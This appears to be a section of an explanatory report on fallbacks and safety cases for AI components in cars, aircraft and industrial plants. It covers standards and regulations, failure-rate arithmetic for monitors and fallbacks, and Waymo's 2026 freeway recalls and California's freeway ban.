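SAE J3016 defines the levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, and who is responsible for the fallback at each level. At Level 2, the driver supervises the car all the time. At Level 3, the conditional automation described earlier, the driver is the fallback. At Level 4, the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without anyone's help, but only within its ODD. At Level 5, it can do so wherever a person could drive. J3016 imposes no requirements, so a company can call its car Level 4 without showing how often the fallback works, unless a law or regulator requires that evidence.

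ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It extends two earlier standards, one on faults in a car's electronics and one on hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a neural network misreading a camera image. Developers are expected to set safety requirements for the AI component, choose data that represents its operational design domain (ODD, the conditions it is designed to operate in), argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring the component in service. The document is voluntary, and as a "publicly available specification" it went through a shorter approval process than a full ISO standard.

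Manufacturers must meet UN regulations to get approval in countries that apply them. Besides the takeover warning described earlier, Regulation 157 requires the car to check itself for failures and recognise when it is about to leave its permitted conditions. In January 2026, the UN's working party on automated vehicles approved a draft regulation covering automated driving systems in general and sent it to its parent forum for a vote in June. The draft requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, submit a safety case and report on how their vehicles perform in service. New UN regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption, so this one would apply in 2027 at the earliest.

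In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles rather than seeking approval before sale. The federal regulator, NHTSA, can act if it finds a safety defect. States decide whether and where driverless cars may operate.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this resilience, but it doesn't require a fallback or set a minimum performance for one.

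The Act originally applied these rules from 2 August 2026 to systems in listed uses, such as safety components of electricity and water supplies, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The digital omnibus, an amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws, but the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. This is one reason EASA's proposal matters for aviation, although it is less binding than the Act.

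### Industrial plants

The most specific official advice on fallbacks is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA, the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security, published in December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, for example in a power station or a water treatment plant.

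The agencies recommend that operators:

- set thresholds for defaulting to non-AI systems, for example when the AI system's outputs fall below performance or safety limits
- limit active control by AI without a person in the loop
- have the plant push data out to the AI system, so that the system has no standing access into the plant's network

The first recommendation is a fallback trigger, but the agencies don't give a numerical threshold, so each operator has to choose its own. The second and third restrict the action scope. Attackers who take over an AI system that only receives data can't use it to reach the pumps and valves.

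The agencies also conclude that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such plants, because they may be unreliable and can invent information. This still allows some industrial uses, such as the drying-plant agent described earlier, which adjusts setpoints while a conventional controller and a separate safety layer enforce the limits. But the agencies' general advice would still call for caution about letting the agent adjust setpoints unattended, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person has to step in.

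A plant that falls back to manual control needs operators who can still run it manually. CISA and its partners warn that reliance on AI can erode this skill, and that false alarms can distract operators and cause unnecessary shutdowns or safety incidents. They state that their guidance imposes no requirements and overrides no existing law.

### What a safety case has to show

Since these texts seldom give numbers, a developer needs another way to show that a system is safe enough. One way is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. Engineers start with a claim about the whole system and divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one with a test, a proof or operating records.

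For the braking car, the main claim might be that the car will hit pedestrians no more than a certain number of times per million hours within its ODD. The smaller claims could be:

- The network makes dangerous errors no more often than a stated rate.
- The monitor detects a stated share of those errors early enough for the car to respond.
- The fallback works a stated share of the time.
- The car does not operate outside its ODD.

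A reviewer can then question each claim separately. For example, engineers may have measured the monitor's detection rate only on clear days, or counted detections that came too late for braking. The reviewer also has to check whether the claims together support the conclusion, because four accurate figures can still give a wrong total if the failures they describe tend to happen at the same time.

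### Adding up the failure rates

Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses 1% of these errors, and the fallback fails once in 1,000 uses. An error becomes a dangerous failure if the monitor misses it, or if the monitor detects it and the fallback fails. Let λ be the network's error rate, m the share of errors the monitor misses and f the chance that the fallback fails. If these are independent, the failure rate is

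λ × [m + (1 − m) × f] = 0.001 × [0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001] ≈ 0.000011 per hour,

or about 1.1 failures in 100,000 hours. Without a monitor, there would be 100. Missed errors account for 1.0 of the 1.1 failures and the fallback for only 0.1, so improving the fallback further would achieve little unless the monitor also improved.

Civil aviation's target of one in a billion flight hours applies to each catastrophic failure condition of a large passenger aircraft. Regulators derived it from past accidents. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them resulted from failures in the aircraft's systems, so system failures had caused about one serious accident per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

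The example's failure rate is about 11,000 times that target. The comparison isn't exact, because many dangerous failures don't end in catastrophe. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may pass without hitting anyone. But even if only one dangerous failure in 100 were catastrophic, the rate of catastrophic failures would be about 110 times the target.

The next table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

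| Situation | Dangerous failures per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 |
| Monitor misses 1% of errors | 1.1 |
| Monitor misses 50% of errors under distribution shift | 50 |
| Monitor misses 1% and raises a false alarm every 10 hours | 11.1 |
| Aviation's target for one catastrophic failure condition | 0.0001 |

The third row changes only the monitor's miss rate, in line with the earlier evidence that monitors can get much worse under distribution shift. The failure rate rises about 46-fold, to one failure in roughly 2,000 hours, and the protection now reduces it by little more than a factor of two.

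The fourth row adds false alarms, which the formula omits even though each one triggers the fallback. One false alarm every 10 hours triggers the fallback 10,000 times in 100,000 hours, and it fails in about 10 of those. At that rate, false alarms cause nine times as many dangerous failures as everything else combined.

A shift in operating conditions usually affects both the network and the monitor. Suppose a car spends 2% of its time in fog, where the network makes a dangerous error every 10 hours and the monitor misses half of them. Over 100,000 hours of driving, fog adds about 100 failures, while the 98% of driving in clear weather adds about one. Testing only in clear weather would underestimate the total by a factor of about 90.

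Gathering enough evidence for a very low failure rate is also difficult. If a network makes a dangerous error every 1,000 hours, the monitor and fallback together could let through no more than one error in a million to meet the one-in-a-billion target. By the statistics Kalra and Paddock used for driverless fleets, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 million dangerous errors, all handled safely. The network would need 3 billion hours of normal operation to make that many errors, as long as it would take to test the whole system directly.

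Engineers can shorten this by deliberately creating errors in simulation, but the result depends on how well they guess which errors will occur. They can also prove mathematically that part of the system works. Aviation already treats software differently from hardware for this reason. Authorities generally don't accept a claimed failure probability for software. They require stricter development and checking for software whose errors would have worse consequences.

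### Narrowing the scope by order

When experience casts doubt on a safety case, a company or a regulator can narrow the ODD. This happened to Waymo's freeway driving several times in 2026. Press accounts give different counts and dates, so the company's recall filings are the best record. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 13 incidents in the spring. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises the November filing, 26E086, which covers 11 more.

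| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cases in Phoenix of cars driving past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and resumed it from 25 June |
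| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Waymo updated its software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide |

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo attributed the May incidents to cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The new software was better at recognising construction zones and gave them more weight. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, and Waymo enabled remote helpers to do more in that situation. Slowing down is a mild fallback of the kind described earlier, but it works only if the car detects that something may be wrong.

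*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo's 6 November update was meant to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into coned-off freeway lanes. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates what appears to be the same event to 5 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a freeway.

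California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by barring Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The restriction took effect on 11 November and became public on 17 November. Waymo also stopped using freeways in its other markets. Until then, it had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

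Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. The company said these incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The other recall concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision and that Waymo had completed the software update for it on 6 November.

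The filings don't include freeway mileage, so nobody can calculate from them whether the June changes lowered the rate of incidents. They show only that the changes did not eliminate the problem. The June report also doesn't include the confidence levels of the cars' software, so it offers no evidence about whether a confidence trigger would have prevented the incidents.

The freeway restriction keeps cars out of closed freeway lanes whatever their networks output, whereas the software remedies require a car to recognise a closed lane. The restriction also took effect before anyone had a complete fix. Its main drawback is that it prevents every freeway trip, including the great majority that would have gone well, and moves some of that driving to city streets, which have their own risks.

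The Los Angeles Times' *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists fleet size, location, speed and weather among the other restrictions that California can impose under its 2026 rules. A limit on fleet size could reduce the number of cars that stop at once in an event like the San Francisco blackout.

### Can a verified wrapper justify an unverified component?

The approach behind ASTM F3269 assumes that engineers can put a simple, verified "wrapper" around a component they cannot verify. Its supporters can point out that a proof about the wrapper covers every possible output of the component, including those nobody thought to test. The proof also stays valid when a company retrains the component, as long as the vehicle, sensors and backup controller do not change.

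The failure-rate calculation also looks better for such a wrapper. A monitor that relies on the network's confidence may miss half of all errors in fog. If a wrapper instead checks altitude with a conventional instrument, its miss rate depends mostly on that instrument, and engineers have decades of failure records for such instruments.

Critics can reply that the proof covers only the rules in the wrapper, and that some important rules can't be checked simply. To follow the rule "never enter a closed lane", for example, a car has to recognise cones, signs and police vehicles. A wrapper that does this with a camera needs its own neural network, which is about as hard to verify as the one it is supposed to guard. If both networks were trained on similar images, they may also miss the same unusual row of cones.

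A list of planned closures is easier to check, and Waymo's June remedy included better identification of planned construction zones. But a list can't include a roadblock that police have just set up. A wrapper could avoid the problem by forbidding freeways altogether, which is in effect what California ordered, but that would mean giving up the service.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that the quality of the component still matters even when the wrapper is verified. A poor component triggers the fallback more often, and each use carries some risk. The proof also depends on the assumptions discussed earlier, such as correct measurements and an accurate model of the brakes.

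EASA's combination of learning assurance and an additional protective layer is easier to defend for components that interpret camera images, because the safety argument doesn't depend entirely on either one. It is also more expensive, since developers need evidence about both the network and the protective layer, and must renew some of it whenever they retrain the network.

For some functions, the safety argument can rest mostly on the wrapper. An aircraft can compare its position with a terrain map, and a plant can reject a temperature setpoint above a fixed limit, without using the learned component. A robotaxi's wrapper can also enforce a speed cap this way. It can't yet keep the car out of closed lanes as reliably, so that part of the safety case has to rest on evidence about how well the car's networks recognise closures.
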